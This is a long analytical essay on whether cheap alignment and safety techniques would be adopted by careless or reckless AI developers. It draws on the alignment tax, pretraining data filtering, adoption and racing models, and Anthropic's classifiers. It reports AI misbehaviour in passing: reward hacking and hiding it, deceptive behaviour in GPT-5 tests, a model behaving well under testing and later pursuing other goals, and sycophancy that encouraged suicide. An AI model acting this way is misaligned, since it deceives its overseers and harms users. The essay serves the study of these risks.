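# Careless and reckless AI developers who would not adopt even cheap alignment techniques

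## Cheap alignment techniques and the developers they might not reach

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably try to do what its developers and users intend. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano, who formerly ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (AXRP podcast, 2021), defines an aligned system as one that "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is the operator. He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to be of use. Such an assistant may misjudge the right thing to do and still count as aligned, as long as they aren't working toward something else.

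Aligning an AI system takes staff time and computing power, and the result may perform worse than an unaligned version. One strategy for reducing the danger from advanced AI is to shrink these burdens until every developer will accept them. The objection is that some developers would skip the work even if it required almost nothing of them, either because they have never thought much about the risk or because they have thought about it and do not believe in it.

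The computer scientist Stephen Casper made a version of this objection in a March 2025 essay. He argued that alignment is enough for safety only if the people in control of AI are dependable and the technology's wider effects on society cause no catastrophe. He thinks it "almost inevitable" that some leading developers will be malicious or reckless once powerful AI spreads. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* calls this the deployment problem, meaning that someone may deploy a dangerous system even though the technology for making it safe exists. The *Playbook* still counts alignment research among the remedies, because such research makes caution easier for everyone.

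### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra money, developer time and computing needed to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one, plus any performance lost. The word "tax" can mislead because it suggests only money, according to the LessWrong forum's entry on the term. With no tax, the aligned system performs just as well as the unaligned one, so a developer might as well align it. With a total tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so a developer must choose between an unaligned system and no system. Reality is probably somewhere between these extremes, according to the entry.

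In a talk that EA Forum's *Alignment tax* dates to April 2020, Christiano described two ways of dealing with the tax. One is for companies and governments to be willing to accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the tax. Researchers can improve algorithms that are easy to align until these compete with the rest, or they can find ways of aligning the algorithms that developers already use. According to LessWrong, reducing the tax succeeds when the added cost of an aligned version is low enough that developers would accept it. This assumes that every developer would accept some added cost, however small, which sceptics of the strategy doubt.

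The two approaches are compatible. A commenter on Casper's essay compared the situation to laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, writing that some people should make high-containment equipment as cheap and easy to use as possible while others press laboratories to use it. Christiano's scheme divides the labour in the same way, but it is still unclear how much making alignment techniques cheaper can achieve without pressure on developers to use them.

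In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the model. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, such as researchers' time and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a base model and having a product aligned well enough to release. Leike converted the performance tax into money by considering how much extra computing the aligned model needs per use to match the unaligned one. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. He thought even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers.

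Leike roughly estimated that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions better than its parent GPT-3, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. By his account, the alignment work took about nine months the first time, but with code and data in hand the team could later produce a good model in three. For most uses, the work improved the model's performance. On average, human raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers have a reason to adopt a technique that improves their product even if they don't care about safety, which helps explain why training from human feedback has spread so widely.

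A cheap technique is a safety measure that costs little compared with building or running the model. This comparison matters more than the percentage the technique adds to the cost of a particular task. Leike gives the example of alignment research by AI systems that would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget. A 1,000 percent tax on that research would bring its total cost to only 11 percent of the budget.

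### Filtering training data: a worked example

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from a large body of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers remove text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. The paper focuses on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers add most safeguards to these models late in training, and an attacker can remove them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on new material). Teaching a model knowledge it never acquired should be harder than removing those safeguards.

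The filter works in two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, mostly from virology and laboratory biology, and keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them. This stage clears about 92 percent of the pretraining documents and takes almost no compute. In the second stage, a small classifier trained to recognise hazardous biology scores the remaining documents, and those above a threshold are removed.

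Training one of the team's models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building and running the full filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83 percent of that number. A simpler version, which used only the keyword list on the main body of text and both stages on a shorter final phase of training, took 0.61 percent. About 70 percent of the full filter's computation went into one-off preparation, mainly using a bigger model to write and label examples for the classifier. A developer who already had a finished classifier would need closer to a quarter of one percent. The share should also fall as models grow, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it.

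The "under 1 percent" figure counts only arithmetic operations, and it somewhat understates the computing resources that filtering requires. The filtering run occupied 80 high-end processors for about a day and a half, or some 2,900 processor-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. Filtering therefore used nearly a fifth as much hardware time as training. Some of the gap between the two measures probably reflects research code that nobody had tuned for speed, and a commercial developer could narrow it.

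The simpler version of the filter made models worse at answering questions about hazardous biology. On questions that a model can't answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model got 43 percent right and the filtered one 34 percent, where guessing would give 25. In a harder format, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the score fell from 36 percent to 27. The average on tests of general knowledge and reasoning did not drop; it was 56 percent without the filter and 58 with it. Filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

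The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. The keyword list alone removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, roughly 35 million out of 410 million. Most of these were probably harmless, because the loss shrank to 0.94 percent when the team kept every document that the classifier rated less than 50 percent likely to be hazardous. Adding the classifier at its stricter setting did not solve the problem. In the final phase of training, where both stages ran, the filter removed 4.96 percent of documents, including an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Standard tests showed no damage from the loss, although O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it may affect a model in ways such tests miss.

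A filtered model can still use hazardous information when a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool supplies it, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Filtering is also easy to get wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was ineffective in one implementation for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

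### Why developers leave a technique unused

When a developer releases a model without any such filter, outsiders can't tell why from the omission alone. There are at least five possible reasons, and they call for different remedies.

Some developers cannot afford to filter pretraining data. A small firm that only fine-tunes someone else's model would have to pretrain its own to use the technique. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* fell under a computing contract worth $476,000, even though the models were never meant to compete with the best of their size. Other developers do not know of the technique, or do not know enough detail to copy it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result.

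A developer may also know the technique well but fear losing a race by using it. Leike's example is DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI launched in 2022 with conservative safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other respects.

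Developers held back by expense, ignorance or competition are cost-sensitive, and would mostly use a technique that was affordable, well documented and harmless to the product. Christiano's second approach suits them well.

The objection concerns the remaining developers. A careless developer gives the risk little or no thought. A reckless developer knows of the claimed risk but goes ahead without the precaution, perhaps because they are confident the danger is imaginary or because they dislike the precaution itself. Either may be cost-insensitive, meaning they would not adopt the technique even at no cost.

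A developer who weighs a technique's expected benefit against its drawbacks, including expense, delay and lost customers, will adopt it when the benefit is greater. If research reduces the drawbacks toward zero, every such developer who sees any benefit will adopt the technique. A reckless developer may see no benefit, or even see harm if they regard a model's refusals as a defect. Such a developer would adopt the technique only if it also improved the product enough to outweigh the drawbacks and any dislike of the technique. A careless developer never makes the comparison, so they may not notice when the drawbacks shrink.

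In Shapira's 2026 interview, Casper attributed some recent failures to neglect of well-known precautions. A ChatGPT update flattered users so heavily that it sometimes encouraged suicide. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and, in a separate episode, undressed people in photographs at users' request. Casper says researchers understood the problems behind the flattery and the praise of Hitler well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them, and that preventing the undressing required no research, only a decision not to offer the function. For every AI catastrophe that strikes a well-meaning developer who followed best practice, he expects 10 or 100 from people who ignore it or intend harm.

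That ratio is a guess, and his examples only partly support it. They show companies leaving cheap fixes unused, but a company rushing to beat its rivals would do this just as a company that did not care would. The companies also eventually patched the faults, which a wholly indifferent developer would have had no reason to do unless someone made the neglect expensive.

### Misuse safeguards and misaligned goals

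Most of the available figures on what developers do concern safety tests and safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Alignment in Christiano's sense is different because it means that a model tries to do what its operator wants, so a perfectly aligned model would help a malicious operator. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, similarly puts malicious use in a separate risk category from malfunctions, which include a possible loss of control.

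BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that only 3 percent of 375 surveyed biological AI tools had any safeguards. That figure is relevant to whether a criminal could use such a tool to make a pathogen. It is at best a hint about whether the tools' makers would adopt a technique for keeping an advanced system from pursuing goals that nobody gave it.

Data filtering is a useful example of a cheap technique, but it too is a defense against misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge but not for propensities, or general tendencies in a model's behavior. They base this partly on other teams' experiments, in which models trained on text filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. A misaligned goal looks much more like a propensity than like precise knowledge, such as a fact about viruses. Progress on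 one kind of safety can even set back another. The 2026 conference paper *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that a realistic intervention may promote alignment under one definition and be counterproductive under another.

Figures on misuse are still useful, because a developer's refusal to run an inexpensive filter is evidence of their attitude to precautions in general. However, the figures probably overstate how much developers would resist alignment techniques. A misuse safeguard protects strangers and sometimes annoys paying customers, whereas a model that ignores instructions causes trouble for its own developer first, and even a careless developer will want to fix it. This self-interest is weakest in what may be the most dangerous case, a model that behaves well throughout testing and later pursues some other goal. Such a model would cause its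 developer no trouble in the meantime, so a careless developer would have no reason to check for the problem.

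## The objection that a lower cost leaves careless developers unchanged

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considered a scenario in which alignment is fairly easy and building a safe, powerful AI system takes only about 10 percent more effort than building a dangerous one. The scenario still alarmed him, because many developers might try to build such systems and some might not make the extra effort.

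Karnofsky compares AI development to a race through a minefield where a single mine can kill all the runners. A developer who hurries may cause a catastrophe, but slowing down may let a less careful developer cause one instead. He divides developers into cautious actors, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious actors, who don't. He hopes the cautious actors together always have enough power to stop the others from deploying misaligned systems, or to stop the systems they do deploy from causing a catastrophe.

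Containment would be hard. *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, the longer version of his argument, describes an imaginary company, Magma, that is within a year of building AI powerful enough to transform the world, and an imaginary international agency that tracks such projects. Magma has to align its system, guard it against theft, and then use it to reduce the danger from everyone else's. If the careful side still falls behind, the agency might ask governments to suppress dangerous projects by cyberattack or the threat of military force. As a last resort, Magma might release a system that could itself cause a catastrophe, if it believed others were about to release something worse. A cheap technique that most developers adopt would make all this easier, but someone would still have to contain the rest.

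Ten percent may be too much in a competitive market, though, as Leike warned, so many of Karnofsky's incautious actors could be cost-sensitive. Some laboratory evidence supports this possibility. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Participants chose it more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and these circumstances mattered more than their general appetite for risk. These were exploratory analyses of a game, and the players weren't running AI companies, but the results suggest that some apparent recklessness is fear of losing, and that a competitor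 with that fear would have little reason to skip a technique that didn't slow it down.

Karnofsky accepts that knowing where misalignment comes from could lead even incautious actors to change how they train their models, and by 2025 he was arguing that careful companies could spread cheap safety measures to the rest of the industry. When a technique costs almost nothing, the objection holds only if cost doesn't affect whether some developers adopt it.

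### Why a large group probably contains holdouts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but he thinks hundreds of people probably would destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, and that the threat of punishment would not deter them all. He calls people who would act destructively even if they would suffer greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual".

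Bostrom argues that shrinking this group would reduce the risk surprisingly little. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one such person, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation with some new technology, and he treats the number as about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. On this scale, halving the group is less than a third of a tenfold step, so he estimates that the risk would fall by only 5 or 10 percent.

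Unlike these people, careless AI developers do not want a catastrophe and would suffer in one. The two groups are alike only in that ordinary incentives fail to move them. For people with normal motives, Bostrom's paper gives some support to cutting costs. He imagines an action that saves each person a fraction X of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. If X were zero, few people would bother, but he suspects that an X below 1 percent could be enough to tempt half the world. By this reasoning, a free precaution would win over nearly everyone with normal motives, but a cheap one might not.

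Persuading nearly everyone is enough to prevent a disaster that would take billions of people to cause, but it may not be enough if a handful could cause one. Bostrom warns that extra care by the first holder of a dangerous technology may achieve nothing if "an onrush of incautious actors" follows. He is more hopeful about technologies that only a few can use, because changing the attitudes of even some of those few could make a real difference. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI models today, and a group that small might contain no holdouts.

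Holdouts can also arise among people who mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe N agents, each of whom can take some action alone. They all want to act only if the action's true value, V, is positive, but none of them knows V. Each agent instead sees V plus a random error, which is independent of the others' errors and zero on average. If p is the chance that a given agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does so is

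1 − (1 − p)^N

When the action's true value V is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the probability p that a given agent takes it is about 16 percent. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action is about half, and with 20 it is 97 percent. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, does not require selfishness or a general bias toward action, because the most optimistic member of the group in effect decides for everybody.

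The same arithmetic applies to projects that need everyone's cooperation, which any one member can spoil. Suppose developers' estimates of a free alignment technique's benefit are normally distributed around the true value, which is one standard deviation above zero. About 16 percent of developers would still judge the technique useless or harmful, even if all of them were honest and public-spirited.

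How well this describes AI companies is debatable. They read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and companies that make the same errors produce fewer lone dissenters. Selection works in the other direction because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the means to carry it out. The people who can build advanced AI are therefore probably more optimistic about it than most.

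A developer who turns down a popular precaution may also be right, having noticed that it doesn't work. Bostrom and colleagues concede that in many historical cases a maverick did good against the wishes of their peers, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, although they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They propose that agents defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote. Most versions of this proposal require agents to recognise when they should defer, which a careless developer is unlikely to do.

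### A simple model of adoption

Developers adopt an alignment technique when the value they see in it, including any improvement to the product, is greater than its full cost. Cutting that cost to zero therefore wins over developers who see some value in the technique, but not enough to justify its original cost. The cut has no effect on developers who see negative value in the technique, or on careless developers, who in effect see none.

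Suppose that eight of 20 developers adopt the technique at its old cost, eight more adopt it at a lower cost, and four never adopt it. Assume also that adopters never cause a catastrophe and that each non-adopter independently has the same chance, p, of causing one. Lowering the cost reduces the number of non-adopters from 12 to 4, so the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 1 − (1 − p)^12 to 1 − (1 − p)^4.

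| Chance that one non-adopter causes a catastrophe | Total risk at the old price | Total risk at the low price | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 4% | 7 |
| 5% | 46% | 19% | 27 |
| 13% | 81% | 43% | 38 |
| 20% | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 94% | 6 |

The force of the objection depends on how dangerous a single careless developer is. If each non-adopter has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the lower cost prevents more than half of the total risk, and it would be odd to dismiss the technique because four developers ignored it. At 50 percent, the four holdouts alone make a catastrophe almost certain. The lower cost removes the most risk in absolute terms at around 13 percent, where the holdouts are dangerous enough to worry about but not so dangerous that it hardly matters whether the other eight developers adopt the technique.

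The table assumes all developers are equally dangerous. If the four holdouts were small firms that each posed a 0.5 percent risk, and the eight developers in the middle still posed 5 percent each, lowering the cost would reduce the total risk from 35 percent to 2 percent. If the holdouts were the industry's leaders, the result would be closer to the bottom row.

The risk from the holdouts accumulates over time. If each developer has a 5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the four holdouts have an 87 percent chance of causing at least one within a decade. With all 12 non-adopters, the chance would be nearly 100 percent. The lower cost therefore mostly delays a catastrophe, which is valuable if cautious developers or governments use the time to build the power of containment that Karnofsky has in mind.

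The table's results also depend on the assumption that systems fail independently. If every system built without the technique shared the same hidden flaw, either all of them would fail or none would. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe would then remain 5 percent whether 12 developers skipped the technique or four. The truth is presumably somewhere between this case and the table, because developers use similar methods but deploy their systems differently.

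More elaborate models also suggest that developers are safer when safety requires less loss of performance, at least if they weigh one against the other. In the racing model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), developers who face little or no trade-off between safety and performance keep safety high even when they are closely matched. When the trade-off is steep, which is more likely according to the paper, subsidies that bring competitors closer together lead them to reduce safety.

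A developer's opinion of a technique doesn't always determine whether they use it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* contrasts two kinds of company. One shares the safety researcher's concerns but is in a hurry, so it picks the measures that add the most safety for their cost. The other acts under pressure from regulators, employees or the public, and picks the measures that will satisfy them. Cost still matters to the pressured company, but it may matter less than how easily outsiders can understand a measure or check that the company has carried it out.

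If pressure from others adds a penalty k for refusing the technique, such as a fine or the loss of valued staff, the developer adopts it when v + k is greater than c. For a developer who dislikes the technique, with v at −2, and faces a cost of 5, the penalty must exceed 7. If the cost falls to zero, the penalty only needs to exceed 2. A lower cost alone will never persuade this developer, but it reduces the pressure that others must apply. However, a developer who gives in to pressure may do the work badly. Redwood Research recommends favouring techniques that still work when the company using them isn't sincerely trying to make them succeed.

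### The dangerous valley

In the model above, a cheap technique can at worst have no effect. A stronger version of the objection is that such a technique can increase the danger. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley problem. It arises because the developer gets much of the benefit from releasing a system, while the rest of the world bears most of the harm if the system causes a catastrophe.

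If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer won't release it, because a disaster would hurt them too and the system probably wouldn't be very useful. If it is very well aligned, the developer will release it and society will be mostly safe, unless the developer misuses it. The problem is the middle range, where a system is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for everyone else. Alignment work that only gets a system to this middle range makes the world less safe.

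Some invented numbers show how wide the valley can be. Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and that a catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion. Release is then profitable on average whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent. Suppose also that release would be worth $5 billion to society and that a catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion. Society then gains on average only if the chance is below half a percent. If a technique cuts the chance from 30 percent to 5 percent, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have held back, at an expected cost to society of $50 billion.

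Guest and colleagues assume that the developer judges the risk fairly accurately, although they note that a developer could also enter the valley unwittingly. A developer who wrongly believes that the 30 percent chance is zero will release the system with or without the technique. If the technique reaches that developer, perhaps built into a model obtained from someone else, cutting the chance to 5 percent is a pure gain. The valley is therefore a problem mainly with developers who were careful enough to wait, and it is only a weak reason against giving cheap techniques to careless ones.

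The effect of the price cut on the 20 developers in the earlier example depends on what the middle eight would have done otherwise. Suppose each developer who adopts the technique still has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 5 percent for a developer who releases a system without it. The price cut lowers the total risk from 58 percent to 50 percent if the middle eight would have released their systems without the technique, but raises it from 36 percent to 50 percent if they would have held their systems back.

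Real companies have behaved in both ways. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless suggested assassinating leading AI researchers. Nobody claims that OpenAI intended to release that version, so safety training seems to have been a condition of release. Microsoft, by contrast, launched its Bing chatbot in 2023 with blatant faults that existing alignment techniques could apparently have reduced, according to Guest and colleagues.

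Guest and colleagues think Microsoft's failure may even have been good for the world, because the chatbot drew attention to alignment without doing much harm. Repairing it could have encouraged false confidence in techniques that might not work on more capable systems. False confidence can lead to the same danger as in the valley, where a developer knowingly accepts a risk that falls mostly on others. The difference is that the developer, and perhaps the public, no longer sees the risk.

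Formal models of competition give the valley limited support. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model that the group built with the political scientist Robert Trager, in which companies choose how much safety to give up for performance. After a breakthrough in safety, a company can keep the same performance at a lower risk, or it can build something more powerful to beat its rivals, much as a driver might go faster because they are wearing a seat belt. This effect, known as risk compensation, usually cancels only part of the benefit of seat belts, but competition between AI companies could cancel all of the benefit of a safety breakthrough. Total risk ends up higher than before only under two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

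The same model suggests that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety. Such companies may already be pushing performance as far as they practically can, so they can't trade extra safety for more performance. Fairly careful companies can, so a small improvement may tempt them to take more risk, and only a large one is sure to help. However, the model leaves out the chance that a safety breakthrough also leads to more powerful technology, which would let careless companies make some of that trade too.

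Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* for two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Making the technology safer can increase the total risk by leading a state to deploy a more powerful and more dangerous version. But past a certain level of safety, every further improvement reduces the risk. That level is lower when the states are more hostile to each other, because hostile states need less encouragement to risk deploying the dangerous version.

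A more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh gives more reason for concern. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a low risk sustains perpetual racing and a high risk rules it out. If that is right, a technique that made AI somewhat safer could restart a race that fear had stopped. But fear can only stop firms that believe in the danger, which again excludes careless developers.

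A 2025 forum post, *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applies similar reasoning to the whole field of AI safety. It calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow deployment until it is solved. Solving such problems brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders don't see. On this view, work on legible problems may be worth little or even do harm, and researchers should concentrate on making the hidden problems visible.

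One commenter distrusts any argument that an improvement is bad because people will respond to it badly. The post restates Christiano's counterargument that researchers may need to practise on visible problems, such as aligning current models, before they can solve less visible ones. The post's reasoning also depends on leaders waiting for a solution before they deploy. Solving a known problem won't make leaders deploy sooner if they would have deployed despite it.

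Guest and colleagues still expect government and foundation funding for alignment to be highly beneficial, as long as others deal with the side effects. For the valley, they suggest licences that would let a regulator block a release that is good for the developer but bad for everyone else, and strong security to keep reckless actors from stealing and deploying unsafe models.

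## The reply that cheap techniques reach most developers who matter

Karnofsky accepts much of the objection but still thinks careful companies should work on making safety measures cheap. He explained his reasoning in July 2025 in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. By then he had joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. He has said himself that he is not neutral. He is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and his case for cheap measures is also a case for working there.

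Karnofsky thinks too many of the people building AI do not believe in the risks, and that some may not even care. He therefore finds it "really weird" that people who worry about AI often picture companies that would all prefer to slow down but dare not do so alone. He imagines someone who would accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world in return for a 10 percent chance of owning the most successful business ever. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would celebrate if it dropped out of the race, and that progress would slow only a little if everybody who shares his fears left the industry. His reply therefore requires careless developers to have some reason to adopt cheap techniques other than agreeing with him about the risks.

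### Reasons to adopt a measure without believing in the risk

A safety idea that sounds good usually has many problems when a company first tries it, and costs more than expected. Karnofsky wants Anthropic to pay that cost and fix the problems, so that other companies can copy something that already works. He compares this to solar power, which became competitive after years of subsidised research.

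Some of Karnofsky's examples are alignment techniques in the strict sense. Developers could search a model's training for cases that accidentally rewarded it for lying, cheating or seeking power, and remove them. Another example addresses reward hacking, in which a model games its task, for instance by writing an app that contains the expected answers instead of code that works them out. Developers can tell the model during training that such tricks are fine, then tell it the opposite once it is in use, so that training doesn't teach it to cheat against instructions. Karnofsky says this apparently works to some extent, and it requires little more than a change of wording. But he warns that efforts to reduce reward hacking may only teach a model to hide it better.

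Reputation could also put pressure on developers, because AI companies compete for the same researchers. If good researchers prefer responsible employers, a company known for its precautions hires better people, and its rivals must improve their own precautions to keep up. Karnofsky adds that better staff give Anthropic some slack to use for safety. But he also predicts that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals could more easily recruit people who want to be at the frontier and win. Researchers may therefore sort themselves between employers, which would limit the pressure on a reckless company and could leave it with fewer staff who object to what it does.

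Company policies can also serve as drafts for the law. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on what Anthropic calls a responsible scaling policy, which ties precautions to a model's abilities. For example, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company must make it hard to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Many outsiders took these policies as promises to stop, whatever competitors did. Karnofsky says he and METR never intended that, and METR's original materials let a company go ahead if its competitors were doing so with equally poor protection, provided it was open about the situation. He wanted the policies to push companies to prepare and to show regulators what workable rules might look like. He finds regulatory progress disappointing overall, but says that most of the rules adopted or likely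 to be adopted borrow heavily from these policies.

Karnofsky's model for pressing companies to adopt cheap measures comes from farm animal welfare. Campaigners once focused on converting individuals to veganism and hoped for an eventual ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy funded advocates who instead asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters was often enough, because the change was cheap and the protests brought bad publicity. Karnofsky estimates that companies have honoured about half of the pledges, maybe more, and considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme.

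These campaigns answer the objection directly, because a grocer who has never thought about hens is careless in much the same way as a developer who has never thought about misalignment. The campaigns did not need to change the grocer's opinion of hens. They applied pressure, and in the adoption model above, a lower cost reduces the penalty that others must impose. But even a campaign that Karnofsky considers a triumph left perhaps half the promises unkept, and buyers can check for cages far more easily than outsiders can check what a company removed from its training data. Karnofsky also expects AI companies to resist protest more than food companies did. He thinks campaigners would spend more of their effort deciding what to ask for, and that once a cheap measure exists, mild pressure might be enough because companies already tell recruits that they care about safety.

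Wiblin raised the case of xAI with Karnofsky. The press had widely covered Grok's praise of Hitler, yet the company was still operating and apparently still hiring. Karnofsky replied that xAI had some concern for safety, since it takes some measures to keep its models from behaving badly and had published its own safety policy. He granted that it may care less than others, and that the industry could settle into a careful group of leaders and a less careful group somewhat behind. He would still prefer that to a world where nobody had tried. His preference depends on whether the careless companies stay behind and whether the careful ones can contain them.

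xAI's policy has survived into a newer version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which concentrates on malicious use, including chemical and biological weapons. By then the law in some places demanded such documents, but xAI had one when Karnofsky spoke in 2025. The format, at least, had reached the company that Wiblin chose as the hard case.

### Training from human feedback

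The best precedent for Karnofsky's strategy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people intend, and Karnofsky says it and related techniques have "definitely spread throughout the AI ecosystem". Companies with very different attitudes to risk use the method, though no law required them to adopt it.

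Karnofsky acknowledges the precedent's obvious weakness. Some people argue that these techniques have spread so well because they are commercial innovations with little to do with safety. The InstructGPT results support this argument, since the training made a better product. The spread of human feedback therefore shows that careless developers adopt useful techniques, but not whether they would adopt one that is cheap and doesn't improve the product.

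Some alignment researchers draw a hopeful conclusion from the same facts. If a technique makes a system more capable as well as better aligned, its alignment tax is negative, and a developer who leaves it out ends up with a less capable system. They propose looking for more such techniques, ideally ones so useful that even a company interested only in profit would have to use them to stay competitive. This would completely solve the problem of careless developers, because they would adopt the techniques without caring about safety, being pressured, or even knowing that the techniques had anything to do with safety.

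Critics reply that training from human feedback has two separate effects. It teaches a model to follow instructions, which customers like, and to refuse some of them, which customers often dislike. A developer can keep the first effect and drop the second by telling the raters to reward only helpfulness. On this view, refusals still carry an alignment tax, but the gains from helpfulness hide it.

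A test of GPT-5 gives some idea of what could be lost if developers train models only to be useful. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put the public version and a "helpful-only" version, trained to be useful but not to be harmless, through situations intended to provoke deceptive behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the public version acted deceptively in about 4 percent of runs and the helpful-only version in 28 percent. These rates don't describe ordinary use, and a company selling a helpful-only model would probably have trained away the lies its customers noticed. Even so, the gap suggests that training a model to be useful, which has the clearest commercial value, does not fully align it.

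Even an alignment technique that improves a product has to compete with other uses of the money. Suppose a million dollars of alignment research makes a model somewhat more capable, while the same sum spent on ordinary research makes it much more capable. A company that cares only about capability will fund the ordinary research. A negative alignment tax therefore guarantees adoption only if the technique is among the cheapest ways to get the improvement. And even if alignment work improves most products, the safest version of a very powerful system could still be harder to build than the most dangerous one.

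Commercial demand also favours alignment that users can see. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* describes improvements ranging from following templates to communicating more transparently. Customers will pay for a model that follows a template, but they have no way to detect a hidden goal, so they will not pay for its absence.

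### Constitutional Classifiers

A technique that doesn't benefit most customers is a fairer test of Karnofsky's strategy. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They defend against misuse, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment. But they use extra computing and occasionally block harmless questions, so a company that cared only about its product would not use them.

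Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. They used a language model to write sample requests and answers for each category, disguised many of the samples with translation and known jailbreaking tricks, and trained two filters on the results. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

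With the filters on, the system refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts not seen in training, compared with 14 percent without them. The filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. They also raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one more query in 260, though Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this increase was not statistically significant. The running cost was too high for the technique to count as cheap by Leike's standard for a competitive market.

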